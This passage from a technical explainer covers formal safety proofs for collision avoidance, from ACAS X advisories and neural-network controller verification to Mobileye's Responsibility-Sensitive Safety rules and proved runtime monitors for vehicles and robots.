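Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues first checked a July 2014 version of the table. They examined 4,461,600 head-on encounters in which ACAS X had not yet given an advisory, and assumed that the pilot reacts at once. In 44,306 of them (1.0%, although the paper gives 1.2%), the table's choice was outside its safe region. In 11,524 of these, the intruder was too close for any advisory to work. In the other 32,782, which the researchers call *counterexamples*, a different advisory would have been safe.

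In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 33 ft/s toward an intruder that is 4,000 ft ahead, 600 ft higher and descending at 25 ft/s. They are closing horizontally at 200 ft/s. If both keep their vertical speeds, they reach the same height after about 10 s, while still more than 1,900 ft apart, and pass each other at 20 s with 560 ft of vertical separation. The table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot responds by leveling off at g/4, the aircraft gains another 68 ft while the intruder descends 500 ft, so they pass about 32 ft apart. The advisory therefore causes a near collision unless ACAS X corrects it in time.

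ACAS X often does correct itself, so its designers objected that the test was too strict. Early in an encounter, the system tends to issue a mild advisory, which it can strengthen later. Suppose that in the level encounter above, it issues "do not descend" when the intruder is still 20,000 ft away. A pilot who stays level has complied and would still collide, so the advisory is not safe. But almost 14 s remain before ACAS X must order a climb.

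Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined a wider category. An advisory is *safeable* if it is safe, or if later advisories can still make it safe. To test whether an advisory is safeable, they calculated the lowest and highest positions the aircraft could have reached by the time a second advisory takes effect. The first advisory passes if the strongest advisory in the same direction is safe from one extreme, or if the strongest reversal is safe from the other. They proved that following safeable advisories also prevents near collisions, then checked whether the advisories in a later version of the table were safe and whether they were safeable. The check covered 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration and took about eight days on 480 processor cores.

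| Check | States | Another advisory would pass | No advisory passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 table, safe | 4,461,600 | 32,782 (0.7%) | 11,524 (0.3%) |
| Later table, safe | about 196 billion | 14.8 to 15.5 billion (about 8%) | 10.4 to 13.5 billion (5 to 7%) |
| Later table, safeable | about 648 billion | 32 to 899 million (0.005 to 0.14%) | 11.0 to 14.2 billion (about 2%) |

The percentages are shares of table entries, not of flights, and many entries describe situations that rarely occur. Many of the 15 billion failures on the stricter test result from design choices. When the researchers turned a large number of these failures into test encounters for the complete system, it resolved many of them with later advisories.

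The safeable counterexamples are more worrying. In one, the intruder is 1,500 ft away and 300 ft higher, and descends at 3,000 ft/min. The aircraft is descending at 2,000 ft/min, and the table advises it to keep descending. The strongest descent ACAS X can order is 2,500 ft/min, so the intruder keeps gaining on the aircraft from above. Because the two close slowly, they stay within horizontal conflict range for 7 s, and no later advisory in the model prevents a near collision. An initial order to climb would have prevented it.

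Even a safeable counterexample does not prove that a collision would occur. The regions are sufficient for safety, but the researchers did not prove that they are necessary. In particular, the test fixes one follow-up advisory in advance, whereas ACAS X can wait to see how the pilot responds to the first advisory.

The number of counterexamples is also a poor measure of danger. In the runs with almost no acceleration during the delay, it fell from 266 million for pilots who react instantly to 32 million for those who take 5 s. It fell because slower pilots have less time to act, which leaves more encounters with no safe solution, and those don't count as counterexamples.

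Jeannin and colleagues proved the first lemma, but they claim only to have tested the second thoroughly. They checked only the grid points, while ACAS X interpolates between them in flight, and they assumed exact knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds. The test was still useful to the FAA's team, which received the counterexamples to use in stress tests. The team had already found the "do not climb" fault in its own simulations and was correcting it.

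### When the intruder does not fly straight

All these results assume that the intruder keeps its course, speed and rate of climb or descent constant. In the level encounter, the aircraft needs 10.6 s to gain 100 ft. If the intruder starts to climb at 600 ft/min just after the advisory, it gains 106 ft in the same time, and the two are at about the same altitude again. The proof does not cover this case, although the intruder's pilot might well climb to avoid a collision too.

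Cleaveland and colleagues replaced the assumption with a limit on how hard the intruder can manoeuvre. They modelled the encounter as a game between two players. In each round, ACAS X gives an advisory, the pilot chooses a vertical acceleration without knowing what the intruder will do, and the intruder then chooses its own. Both aircraft fly on until the next round. They proved that under certain conditions the pilot has a winning strategy, meaning a way to fly that avoids a near collision whatever the intruder does within its limits. The proof therefore covers a confused intruder pilot as well as a malicious one.

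Any guarantee has to limit how the intruder can move, because nobody can guarantee an escape from an intruder that is strictly more agile. Three of the seven game models let the intruder change its vertical speed, and three others, which are intermediate steps, do not let it manoeuvre at all. Only one lets it turn, and in that model ACAS X gives a single advisory for the whole encounter. The target climb rates are also relative to the intruder, so a target of 1,500 ft/min means climbing at 2,100 ft/min when the intruder is climbing at 600 ft/min.

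The conclusion is also weaker for a pilot with a few seconds to react. The earlier theorem covers every flight path that complies with a safe advisory, so a pilot who complies cannot choose badly. A winning strategy guarantees only that a good choice exists, though it does so against a much more realistic intruder.

Neither proof covers a pilot who does something entirely different from what the advisory says. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. Only training and procedures can make sure that pilots follow the advisory in such a case.

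### Replacing the table with a network

A table this large is hard to store on aircraft computers, which have little memory. A common remedy is to train a much smaller neural network to reproduce the table's scores and install that instead. This learned policy may differ from the table in places that nobody has tested. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) takes this approach with two open-source systems, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, which were inspired by early versions of ACAS X and stood in for it because parts of it were not public. The study calculated which states the aircraft could reach under the networks' advice and found both systems safe, though they are research models rather than equipment on airliners.

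Network verifiers are programs that can prove statements about what a network does. The networks here consist mostly of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we fix which units output zero, the network is a linear function, and a computer can decide exactly whether any input in a given range leads to a forbidden output. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of zero and nonzero units, so the verifier's main task is to rule out large groups of them at once.

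Genin, Papusha and colleagues report in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* that networks for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, have become a standard benchmark for these programs. Researchers have verified about 50 properties of these networks, such as giving no alert when the intruder is distant and much slower.

Such properties concern a single decision, but a collision results from a series of decisions and the flight between them. A network could satisfy all 50 properties and still steer an aircraft into an intruder through a series of decisions that each look reasonable. Other tools analyze the network and the aircraft together, but only over a limited time, usually seconds. They approximate the set of states the aircraft could have reached, and the approximation errors prevent a guarantee without a time limit.

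### How VerSAILLE turns an envelope into a specification

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, avoid following the aircraft through time, because the proof of the control envelope has already done so. Their method, VerSAILLE, has four steps:

1. Engineers prove a control envelope safe for unlimited time, or take an existing proof. This also gives them an invariant.
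2. An existing tool, ModelPlex, converts the envelope into a formula that states which control actions are allowed in each state.
3. The specification for the network is then: in every state that satisfies the invariant, the network's output satisfies this formula.
4. A network verifier checks the specification. If it holds, the safety proof of the envelope also applies to the network.

The braking vehicle is an example of such a specification. At 20 m/s, its invariant requires at least 40 m of distance, and its envelope allows acceleration only from about 42.8 m. The verifier searches for a speed and distance within the invariant at which the network accelerates although the envelope forbids it. A network that accelerates at 20 m/s with 42.5 m left fails, even if it behaves correctly everywhere else. With 30 m left, the specification does not restrict the network, because no controller could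 stop the vehicle in time.

Together, the two proofs give a guarantee with no time limit. The verifier shows that the network chooses an allowed action in any state within the invariant, and the envelope's proof shows that any allowed action keeps the vehicle within the invariant. The same argument then applies to every later decision. To make this rigorous, Teuber and colleagues also describe the network as a program in differential dynamic logic, which gives "the system with the network in place of the envelope" an exact meaning.

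The specifications contain squares and products, such as the square of the speed, but network verifiers accept only linear conditions. The researchers therefore built a second tool, Mosaic, which divides the question into simpler ones, encloses the curved boundaries between straight ones, and passes the result to an ordinary verifier. The straight boundaries can produce false alarms, so Mosaic checks each possible counterexample with exact arithmetic. It either proves that the network meets the specification or lists every region of inputs where the network violates it.

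Teuber and colleagues tried the method on adaptive cruise control, steering under uncertainty and the vertical collision avoidance networks. For the aircraft, they proved some scenarios safe for unlimited time. In the others, the networks broke the specification, and Mosaic listed all the regions where this happens. Engineers can use this list to retrain a network or decide where a fallback controller must take over.

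Mosaic covers every value in a scenario, whereas Jeannin and colleagues' check of the FAA's table tested 648 billion points and left the space between them unchecked. But Mosaic's counterexample regions need the same careful interpretation. A network trained to imitate a table that postpones alerts will probably postpone them too, so some violations may come from the table's design rather than from faulty training.

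A safety proof built on the original regions still assumes that the pilot responds in time, the intruder flies straight and the sensors make no errors. Using a network adds the assumption that its calculations are exact, although an aircraft computer rounds its numbers.

### Why the proof could be reused

Jeannin and colleagues developed the safe regions for a table, but an envelope covers any controller that stays inside it, so the same proof can apply to a network. This transfer was possible for two reasons. First, the network's inputs are a few physical quantities, such as the intruder's relative height and both vertical speeds, that also appear in the equations of motion, so an engineer can write the condition on the network directly in terms of its inputs. Second, the requirement was already stated in numbers, 500 ft and 100 ft, before anyone trained a network to meet it. For a network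 whose input is a camera image, nobody can write down which combinations of pixels mean "intruder 300 ft above", so the third step of VerSAILLE could not be carried out.

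## Road vehicles: the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety rules

An aircraft that receives a collision advisory usually has one intruder to avoid and plenty of room to avoid it. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway has neighbours on all sides, and if they close in on it, no manoeuvre can prevent a collision. Nobody can prove that a car in such traffic will never be in a collision. Researchers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, therefore proposed a weaker goal, that the car never *causes* a collision. They call their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*).

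The researchers turned to proof because they considered testing hopeless. By their figures, human driving leads to about one fatal accident per million hours, and they argue that the public will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Testing for that rate would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software. Even then, a car that averages one fatal accident per billion hours would have a 37% chance of finishing the test without one. Simulation doesn't solve the problem, because real drivers may react to a new driving style in ways the simulator doesn't model.

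### Five rules and a definition of danger

RSS starts from five rules that any driving instructor would recognise:

1. Don't run into the car ahead.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way if another driver fails to give it.
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

Tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, requires people to take "reasonable care" not to injure others. RSS is an attempt to express one interpretation of that duty in numbers. It defines one safe distance along the lane and another across it. Two cars are in a *dangerous situation* when both distances are too short at once. It is not dangerous for only one to be too short. For example, cars side by side in neighbouring lanes have no gap along the lane, and a car following another has no gap across it.

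The *proper response* is what each car must then do, and it depends on which distance became too short last. If two cars are side by side and one drifts towards the other, they must stop moving closer sideways. If one car has come too close behind another, the follower must start braking within a fixed response time, during which it may still accelerate up to a limit. It must then brake at a guaranteed rate until the distance is safe again. The car in front must not brake harder than a stated maximum. When two cars meet head-on in one lane, both must brake.

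Each car works out its response to every neighbour separately and follows the strictest one. This works because the lengthwise responses only set upper limits on a car's acceleration. If RSS also required a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, a car with a tailgater behind it and a braking lorry ahead would have to accelerate and brake at the same time. The pair-by-pair calculation would then fail, and the proof would fail with it.

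### Where the proof needs every driver to comply

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if all road users follow the rules, there are no collisions. Two cars that are not in danger, for example because neither has set off, cannot collide without first entering a dangerous situation. When they enter one, they are still just far enough apart for the proper response to succeed, because that is how RSS defines a safe distance. The response continues until the cars are out of danger or no longer approaching each other, and the same argument applies from the next safe moment. The invariant is that every pair of cars is either at a safe distance or carrying out a response that began at a safe distance.

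The proof assumes more about other drivers in some situations than in others. On a single-lane road where nobody reverses, it assumes only that the car ahead brakes no harder than the maximum rate. Even this can depend on third parties, because a car that hits a stationary lorry stops far more abruptly than it could by braking. When cars are oncoming or side by side, the proof assumes that both respond. For example, a car that brakes to a standstill will still be hit if the oncoming car doesn't stop.

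Guarding against obstacles hidden from view would require the most caution. Suppose a car follows another at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 42 m behind, and the leader swerves at the last moment around a stationary car. With half a second to react and 6 m/s² of braking, the follower needs 90 m to stop and has less than 50 m. A car that always allowed for a stationary car hidden in front of its leader could not drive normally on a motorway. RSS therefore lets the follower assume that no such car is there, because a leader who kept a safe distance would have had to brake long before. If the leader breaks the rule, the follower crashes into the stationary car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that nobody is clearly responsible for this accident, because the follower obeyed the rules and the leader was not in the collision.

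The paper then proves that such accidents cannot happen if everyone complies, including drivers not involved in the collision. The proof as written has a gap, because it assumes that whatever blocks the view is another road user who follows the rules. The paper's first example of a blocked view is a building or fence. That case probably needs a separate argument, based on the speed limits that RSS lets drivers assume for hidden vehicles.

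### The following distance

Call the rear car's speed v and the front car's speed w. The response time is ρ, and the rear car may accelerate at up to a while it lasts. The rear car then brakes at b or more, and the front car brakes at B or less. In the worst case the front car brakes at B immediately and stops after w²/2B. The rear car accelerates for the whole response time, covering vρ + aρ²/2, and then needs (v + aρ)²/2b to stop from its higher speed. The smallest safe gap is the difference:

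d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are the acceleration rule from the braking example, with the response time in place of the control cycle. The last term is the credit for following a moving car instead of approaching a wall.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s. The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 s, and the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15.4 m before it brakes and reaches 31.5 m/s, while the front car can stop in 56.25 m. If the rear car then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 124 m to stop, so the initial gap must be 83 m. At 6 m/s² it needs 82.7 m, so the gap must be 42 m. Changing the assumed braking rate, which depends on the brakes and tyres, roughly halves the required gap, though the proof is the same in both cases. The other parameters also affect the gap, as these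 changes to the 42 m case show.

| Change | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 42 m |
| Rear car can count on only 4 m/s² | 83 m |
| Response takes 1 s instead of 0.5 s | 66 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 m/s² | 53 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 98 m |

Suppose the manufacturer sets the rear car's minimum braking at 6 m/s², but on a wet day its tyres deliver only 4 m/s². If the rear car is following at 42 m and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car hits it at about 18 m/s (65 km/h). Rain would presumably weaken the front car's braking too. But if both cars lose a third of their braking, the required gap rises to 55 m, and the rear car, still following at 42 m, hits the front one at about 10 m/s.

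Validating the rule therefore mostly means validating its parameters, and no single manufacturer can validate all of them. The rear car cannot measure how hard the car ahead can brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters, with different values for wet or icy roads and for human and robotic drivers. They see a trade-off in choosing these values, because a high B makes the assumption about the front car almost always true but also makes the rear car drive as if every car ahead were about to stop suddenly.

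Even the meaning of b is not settled. In the 2017 paper it is the least braking that the rear car must apply, but Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an introduction for logicians, describes it as the most braking that is still comfortable. The example values he quotes, 0.3 s, 2 m/s², 4 m/s² (for b) and 8 m/s², give a gap of 70 m at 30 m/s. A car in trouble can brake harder than 4 m/s² if that is only a limit of comfort, but not if it is all that the road surface allows.

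Hasuo stresses that the proof also requires b to be smaller than B, meaning that the rear car's assured braking is weaker than the front car's hardest. For example, suppose a car at 30 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² is behind a lorry at 20 m/s that can manage only 4 m/s². Ignoring the response time, the car stops in 56.25 m and the lorry in 50 m, so the formula requires a gap of 6.25 m. But the car gains 12.5 m on the lorry before slowing to the lorry's speed, so a gap of 10 m satisfies the formula and the car still hits the lorry after about 1.4 s. An engineer who set the parameters for each vehicle separately could violate the condition without noticing, because the formula doesn't check it.

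### What other researchers found when they formalised the rules

The original proofs are written in ordinary mathematical prose. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, rewrote the basic rules for a straight road precisely enough to enter them directly into a theorem prover, a program that checks proofs line by line. While doing so, they found "a couple of problems/inconsistencies" in the 2017 definitions. They offered five statements about the rules, including one about what happens when some cars do not comply, as challenges for automatic verification tools. None of the nine tools they examined could express these statements.

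*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates the RSS rules in deontic logic, a formal language for obligation and permission, to look for a different kind of ambiguity. RSS obliges drivers to avoid aggressive driving and permits them to drive assertively, but its equations do not express obligation or permission explicitly. With the rules in deontic logic, a program can check whether the duties are consistent.

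In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used KeYmaera X, the proof program from the braking example, to prove that cars which keep the required following distance and respond properly do not collide. Their invariant is that the point where the rear car could stop is never past the point where the front car could stop. They also proved that the distance is minimal. If the cars start even slightly closer together, some behaviour that the rules allow leads to a crash. An engineer who finds 83 m too long therefore cannot shorten it with a better formula, and has to justify different parameters or allow a different response, such as swerving.

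Strauss and Mitsch proved the same two results for cars that meet head-on, but left sideways movement for later work. They could treat forward and backward driving as separate cases because a car must stop before it can reverse. They couldn't separate leftward and rightward movement in the same way, because a car can drift left and then right without stopping. Their proof therefore does not cover rule 2, on cutting in.

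A related project started from the law instead of from RSS. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic tells drivers to keep a safe distance but gives no figure. In *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* (Rizaldi and Immler, 2026), the rule becomes a definition in the theorem prover Isabelle, together with programs that decide whether a given pair of cars obeys it. The proof treats each car as a point (the front bumper of one and the rear bumper of the other) and assumes that neither reverses. If both cars brake as hard as they can, there are three cases:

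- The rear car stops before the place where the front car began to brake. No collision is possible.
- The rear car would stop level with or beyond the front car's stopping point. A collision is certain.
- The rear car stops somewhere between the two. A collision happens only if the cars' positions coincide while both are still moving, which the checker can decide by solving a quadratic equation.

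The car behind the lorry falls under the third case, and the checker detects the collision that the RSS formula misses. It can do so because Rizaldi and Immler do not assume that the rear car has the weaker brakes. Such a checker could examine recorded drives after an accident or test a planned manoeuvre before the car carries it out. Like RSS, it needs correct values for speed, distance and braking.

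### Planning a manoeuvre backwards from its goal

The RSS rules prevent collisions but do not ensure that the car reaches its goal. For example, a self-driving car that develops a fault in the fast lane may have to stop at a certain point on the hard shoulder. If it brakes every time another vehicle comes too close, it may run out of room to reach the shoulder, or stop in a live lane, even though it has obeyed every rule. *Goal-aware RSS*, which Hasuo and others developed at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, requires engineers to prove that the car will reach its goal as well as avoid collisions.

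The method uses a program logic called differential Floyd–Hoare logic, or dFHL. Its statements have four parts, written {A} α {B} : S. Such a statement means that if condition A is true at the start and the car carries out the control program α, then the program finishes, B is true at the end, and S is true throughout. For pulling over, S means that there is no collision and B means that the car is stopped at the chosen spot. Pure safety proofs usually have the weakness that a car can satisfy them by never moving. In dFHL, α must finish with B true, so a car that never moves cannot satisfy the statement unless it is already at the spot.

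Two such statements can be joined. If α takes the car from A to B, and β takes it from B to C, then α followed by β takes it from A to C. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) describes how this works for pulling over. Engineers split the manoeuvre into sub-scenarios such as "change to lane 2" and "change to lane 3", each with its own goal and response. They then work backwards from the last sub-scenario, adding each one's starting condition to the goal of the one before it, until they have a single starting condition for the whole manoeuvre.

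A hypothetical car travelling at 20 m/s must change lanes twice and then stop at a chosen spot. It brakes at 4 m/s² and takes 4 s to change lanes. It needs 50 m to stop and travels 80 m during each lane change, so it must begin the second change at least 130 m before the spot and the first at least 210 m before it. If only 200 m remain, the proof does not cover this plan, and the car needs a later stopping place or another plan. The real condition also includes safe distances to the cars in each lane. It depends only on current positions and speeds, so the car can check it before starting the first lane change.

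The result still depends on the other drivers. In *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*, Haydon, Bondu and colleagues (2023) divide the safety claim into a lemma that there is no collision if all vehicles comply with the RSS rules, and an assumption that all vehicles do comply. They prove only the lemma. They argue that the assumption is realistic because the rules are simple enough to serve as industry standards and demand little of people (pedestrians must not jump onto motorways, for instance). Car makers can build their own vehicles to comply, but the police and the courts have to enforce compliance by everyone else.

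The same study extends the method to junctions, where each vehicle's choices affect the other's and the number of cases grows quickly. Engineers describe each vehicle separately, as a graph of driving modes with conditions for moving from one to the next. A program combines the graphs and computes a starting condition from which the manoeuvre is safe. In the experiments, the condition was safe, as expected from the proof, and not excessively cautious. The scenario is one car turning right across the path of one oncoming car, with traffic keeping left as in Japan. Adding a cyclist on the inside of the turn, or a second oncoming car behind the first, would require a new model and another run of the program.

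### Collisions without blame

Under RSS, a road user is responsible for a collision if they failed to respond properly. A critic can object that this protects the manufacturer better than it protects the public, and Hasuo himself counts clearer limits on manufacturers' liability among the benefits of RSS. Two pedestrian examples in the 2017 paper illustrate the objection. In one, a person standing in a residential street is assumed to accelerate at no more than 2 m/s² for half a second and then slow down at the same rate. They move at most 50 cm, so the car must be able to stay at least that far away. A child who keeps accelerating for a full second covers a metre. In the other example, the car is not responsible for hitting someone who steps out against a red light when the car is too close to stop.

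Defenders of RSS reply that no rule can protect a car from everyone, and that the fifth rule requires more than avoiding blame. If another driver does not respond properly, the car must assume that the driver will carry on as before and look for an evasive manoeuvre that does not break its duties towards anyone else. If one exists, the car must take it. The rule is sensible, but its guarantee is much weaker, because the other driver may do something different a moment later. The theorem also puts no limit on how often blameless cars crash. That depends on how often other people break the rules, and only accident data can show whether cars that follow RSS have fewer collisions.

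### When the car misjudges what is around it

All the formulas use the vehicles' true positions and speeds. If a car estimates that the one ahead is travelling at 30 m/s when its true speed is 29 m/s, it leaves a gap of 42 m where the formula requires 45.5 m. If it fails to detect the other car at all, it does not respond to it.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing in a separate part of their design, which uses at least two independent systems to detect each object. They claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving are enough to validate it. This claim depends on the systems failing independently, whereas independence between assumptions made almost no difference in the union bound. Suppose each system misses a dangerous object once in 32,000 hours. If the misses are independent, both systems fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if one miss in a thousand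 has a shared cause, such as fog, both fail together about once in 32 million hours, which is 30 times too often.

Hasuo mentions two other ways to cope with errors. Researchers have worked out versions of the rules that tolerate a given amount of measurement error, but these require vehicles to keep more distance. Others have proposed that neural networks output a confidence score for what they detect, which helps only if the score is low when the network is wrong.

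### One proof for each kind of scenario

Each RSS rule is written for a specific scenario, such as following in one lane, cutting in or crossing. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) warns that pen-and-paper derivations will not keep up with the number of rules required. Applying a rule in the wrong scenario can also make a vehicle seem safer than it is. Haydon and colleagues cite a test in the driving simulator CARLA, in which an autopilot behaved dangerously at a junction even though a published library of RSS rules was supervising it. The library had in effect applied the single-lane following rule, which does not cover crossing traffic.

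Hasuo answers that proved rules accumulate. A correct proof stays correct, so engineers can use each rule for decades and add new ones. He also points out that an incomplete set of rules still makes the car safe in the scenarios those rules cover, provided the car switches to a simple backup controller whenever it is about to break one. The CARLA case suggests that the car must also reliably recognise which scenario it is in.

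Another approach would be to replace the endless list with a few general types of situation, such as a merge, a crossing or a stretch of open road. Each type would define a free space in which the car may move, much like the protection zones in the metro proofs. Engineers would prove one control policy safe for each type, and prove that each policy leaves the car in a state from which the next one is safe. The car would then be safe on any route made up of these types, provided that it correctly identified the type of situation and the extent of the free space, and that other vehicles stayed within the limits assumed in the policies.

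### What caution costs in traffic

A lane of 5 m cars travelling at 30 m/s carries about 2,300 cars an hour with 42 m gaps and about 1,200 with 83 m gaps. If every car allowed for the one ahead to stop instantly, the gaps would have to be 98 m and the lane would carry about 1,050. Other drivers are also more likely to cut into long gaps, and the car behind then has to slow down to restore its gap.

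Supporters of RSS accept this drawback and try to reduce it. Hasuo lists rules that allow swerving as well as braking, rules that take turn signals into account, and parameters that differ between cities, motorways and driving cultures. Each of these adds assumptions. A rule that allows swerving depends on the next lane being free, and one that uses turn signals depends on other drivers noticing them. Shorter response times and better brakes would reduce the gap without new assumptions about other people, but engineers would have to show that every car in service has them.

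### Standards and products in 2025 and 2026

The proposal that regulators fix the parameters has so far led to a standard, IEEE 2846, that names the assumptions but does not set their values. The engineering association IEEE published it in April 2022. According to the scope statements in IEEE's *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, the standard lists, for a set of scenarios, the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in their safety models. It is meant to be neutral between technologies, so a manufacturer can follow it without adopting RSS. It does not cover errors of perception and prediction, and it states that it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

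Two more documents have followed. The first, IEEE 3321, dates from April 2025, according to IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026). It is a recommended practice that helps developers decide which scenarios and assumptions apply to their vehicle, and how to find and validate suitable values. The second, IEEE 2846a, is an amendment that adds more scenarios and types of road user. Its approved draft was on sale in May 2026, and the working group planned to issue the final text that summer. US regulators occasionally attend the group's meetings as observers.

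Strauss and Mitsch report that Mobileye has used RSS as the basis of its self-driving car. In May 2026, eight companies had active voting rights in the working group: Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. Mobileye was not one of them. A company that joins shows an interest in common assumptions, but its cars may not follow RSS or any other proved rule.

In principle, RSS, like any control envelope, can also apply to end-to-end driving systems, in which one neural network turns camera images directly into steering and braking. But the formula needs the distance and speed of the car ahead, and such a network may never calculate them in a form engineers can read. To hold the network to a following distance of 42 m, engineers would have to add a second system that measures the gap.

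## A proved monitor around an unproved controller

A system that measures the gap can also supervise the network. In the *Simplex architecture*, an untrusted controller drives the vehicle while a runtime monitor checks its decisions. If the next step could take the vehicle out of the safe region, a simple proved controller takes over, for example by braking. Control engineers introduced the architecture in the 1990s to upgrade control software on running systems. A Simplex monitor checks only the decisions the network actually makes, whereas VerSAILLE, the method from the aircraft case, checks every decision a network could make before anyone uses it. The monitor therefore also works for networks that are too large to verify.

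### Three lemmas, and none about the untrusted controller

The safe region here contains the states from which the backup controller can keep the target property true. The safety proof has three lemmas:

1. The monitor switches in time. If it accepts a decision, the system will still be in the safe region when the next decision is due.
2. The backup works. From any state in the safe region, it keeps the target property true and the system inside the region.
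3. Switching does no harm. Each handover, in either direction, leaves the system in a state where the new controller may start.

The rest of the proof is by induction over control cycles. The system starts in the safe region. In each cycle, either the monitor accepts the untrusted controller's decision or the backup makes one, and in both cases the system is still in the region at the end of the cycle. The argument doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller reached its decision. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* expresses this by giving that controller the specification "true", which every program meets.

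Two practical demands remain. The untrusted program must not be able to overwrite the monitor's memory, and it must deliver its decisions on time.

### Is the chosen action allowed?

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) presents the tool that produces VerSAILLE's formula for the allowed actions and proves that the formula is correct. During operation, the tool's monitor checks whether the model allows the chosen action and whether the world's behavior matches the model.

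For the vehicle in the braking example, the action check is the 42.8 m rule. Suppose a learned policy outputs a command to accelerate while the vehicle is moving at 20 m/s. If the obstacle is 45 m away, the monitor allows the command. If it is 42 m away, the monitor overrides the policy and the vehicle brakes. If the vehicle had accelerated for that one cycle, it would have reached 20.2 m/s and needed 40.80 m to stop, with only 39.99 m left. Even with full braking from then on, it would have hit the obstacle at nearly 3 m/s.

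Some monitors must act earlier. In *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, the monitor checks only the vehicle's position and speed, and a switch takes effect one cycle later. While attempting the proof, the researchers found that such a monitor has to look two cycles ahead and assume full acceleration in both. For the braking vehicle at 20 m/s, that means 4.04 m of travel and 41.62 m to stop, or 45.7 m in total, so this monitor would already switch to the backup at 45 m.

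### Is the world behaving as the model says?

The second check compares successive sensor readings with the model of the vehicle and its surroundings, which control engineers call the *plant*. An exact comparison would raise constant false alarms because sensors are imperfect, so ModelPlex can use a looser condition that is still strong enough for the proof.

A slow ground robot shows how this works. It drives towards an obstacle at speed v, and at most ε seconds pass between its decisions. When it takes a new reading, t seconds after the last decision, the check requires

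t ≤ ε and d ≥ v(ε − t)

where d is the newly measured distance. In words, the robot must still have room to keep driving until the latest moment at which its next decision could come. Take a speed of 25 cm/s and an ε of 0.22 s. If the robot was 10 cm away at its last decision, the model predicts a distance of 5 cm after 0.2 s. The check accepts any reading of at least 0.5 cm. It therefore tolerates a noisy sensor, and even an obstacle that has crept 4 cm closer. A lower reading means that something has happened that the proof does not allow for.

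The two checks have different consequences when they fail. If the controller chooses a forbidden action, the backup takes over and the proof still applies. The backup can also take over if the world departs from the model, but nobody has proved that it will succeed in that case.

On the wet road from the braking example, the alarm comes too late. The vehicle starts braking at 20 m/s with 40 m left, and its brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of the assumed 5. After one cycle of a tenth of a second, it is moving at 19.6 m/s with 38.0 m left. Under the model, it needs 38.4 m to stop from that speed, so the check fails and raises an alarm. But on this road the vehicle needs 48 m, and it will hit the obstacle whatever the backup does. To prevent the collision, engineers would have had to allow for weak brakes in the original proof. More generally, Mitsch and Platzer point out that no guarantee is possible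 unless the real system's deviation from the model has a known limit. Without one, the check also misses anything that happens between two sensor readings.

### From a proved model to machine code

A monitor derived in this way is a formula about exact real numbers, and *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that a real computer cannot execute it without error. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) built a chain of tools that turns a proved model into machine code for the monitor and its backup. They tried it on the ground robot described above.

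The robot's model is simpler than that of the braking vehicle, because it assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. The robot may drive at any speed up to its maximum V if the distance d is at least εV, and otherwise it must stop. The action check that ModelPlex derives from this model is, in essence:

(d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ new speed ≤ V) or new speed = 0

The full formula also requires the controller to reset the timer and leave the distance reading unchanged. Without that last condition, a faulty controller could make an unsafe speed look safe by altering the measurement.

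The chain has seven links, and the evidence for them differs.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The modelled robot never drives into the obstacle | Proof in KeYmaera X |
| The monitor and backup keep any controller within the model | Proof in KeYmaera X |
| The computer's limited arithmetic never approves an action that exact arithmetic forbids | Proof in Isabelle |
| The monitor program carries out the checks correctly | Proof in HOL4, another theorem prover |
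| The machine code does what the program says | Existing proof of the compiler, CakeML |
| The sensor and motor software works correctly | Assumption |
| The robot and the obstacle move as the model says | Check during operation |

The program stores a lower and an upper bound for each value instead of a single rounded number, so a comparison can be true, false or unknown. Suppose the bounds on the required distance are 5.4 and 5.6 cm, and the measured distance is 5.5 cm. The result is "unknown", which the program treats as a failed check, so it stops the robot. Rounding can therefore cause an unnecessary stop, but it can never cause the program to allow a forbidden action.

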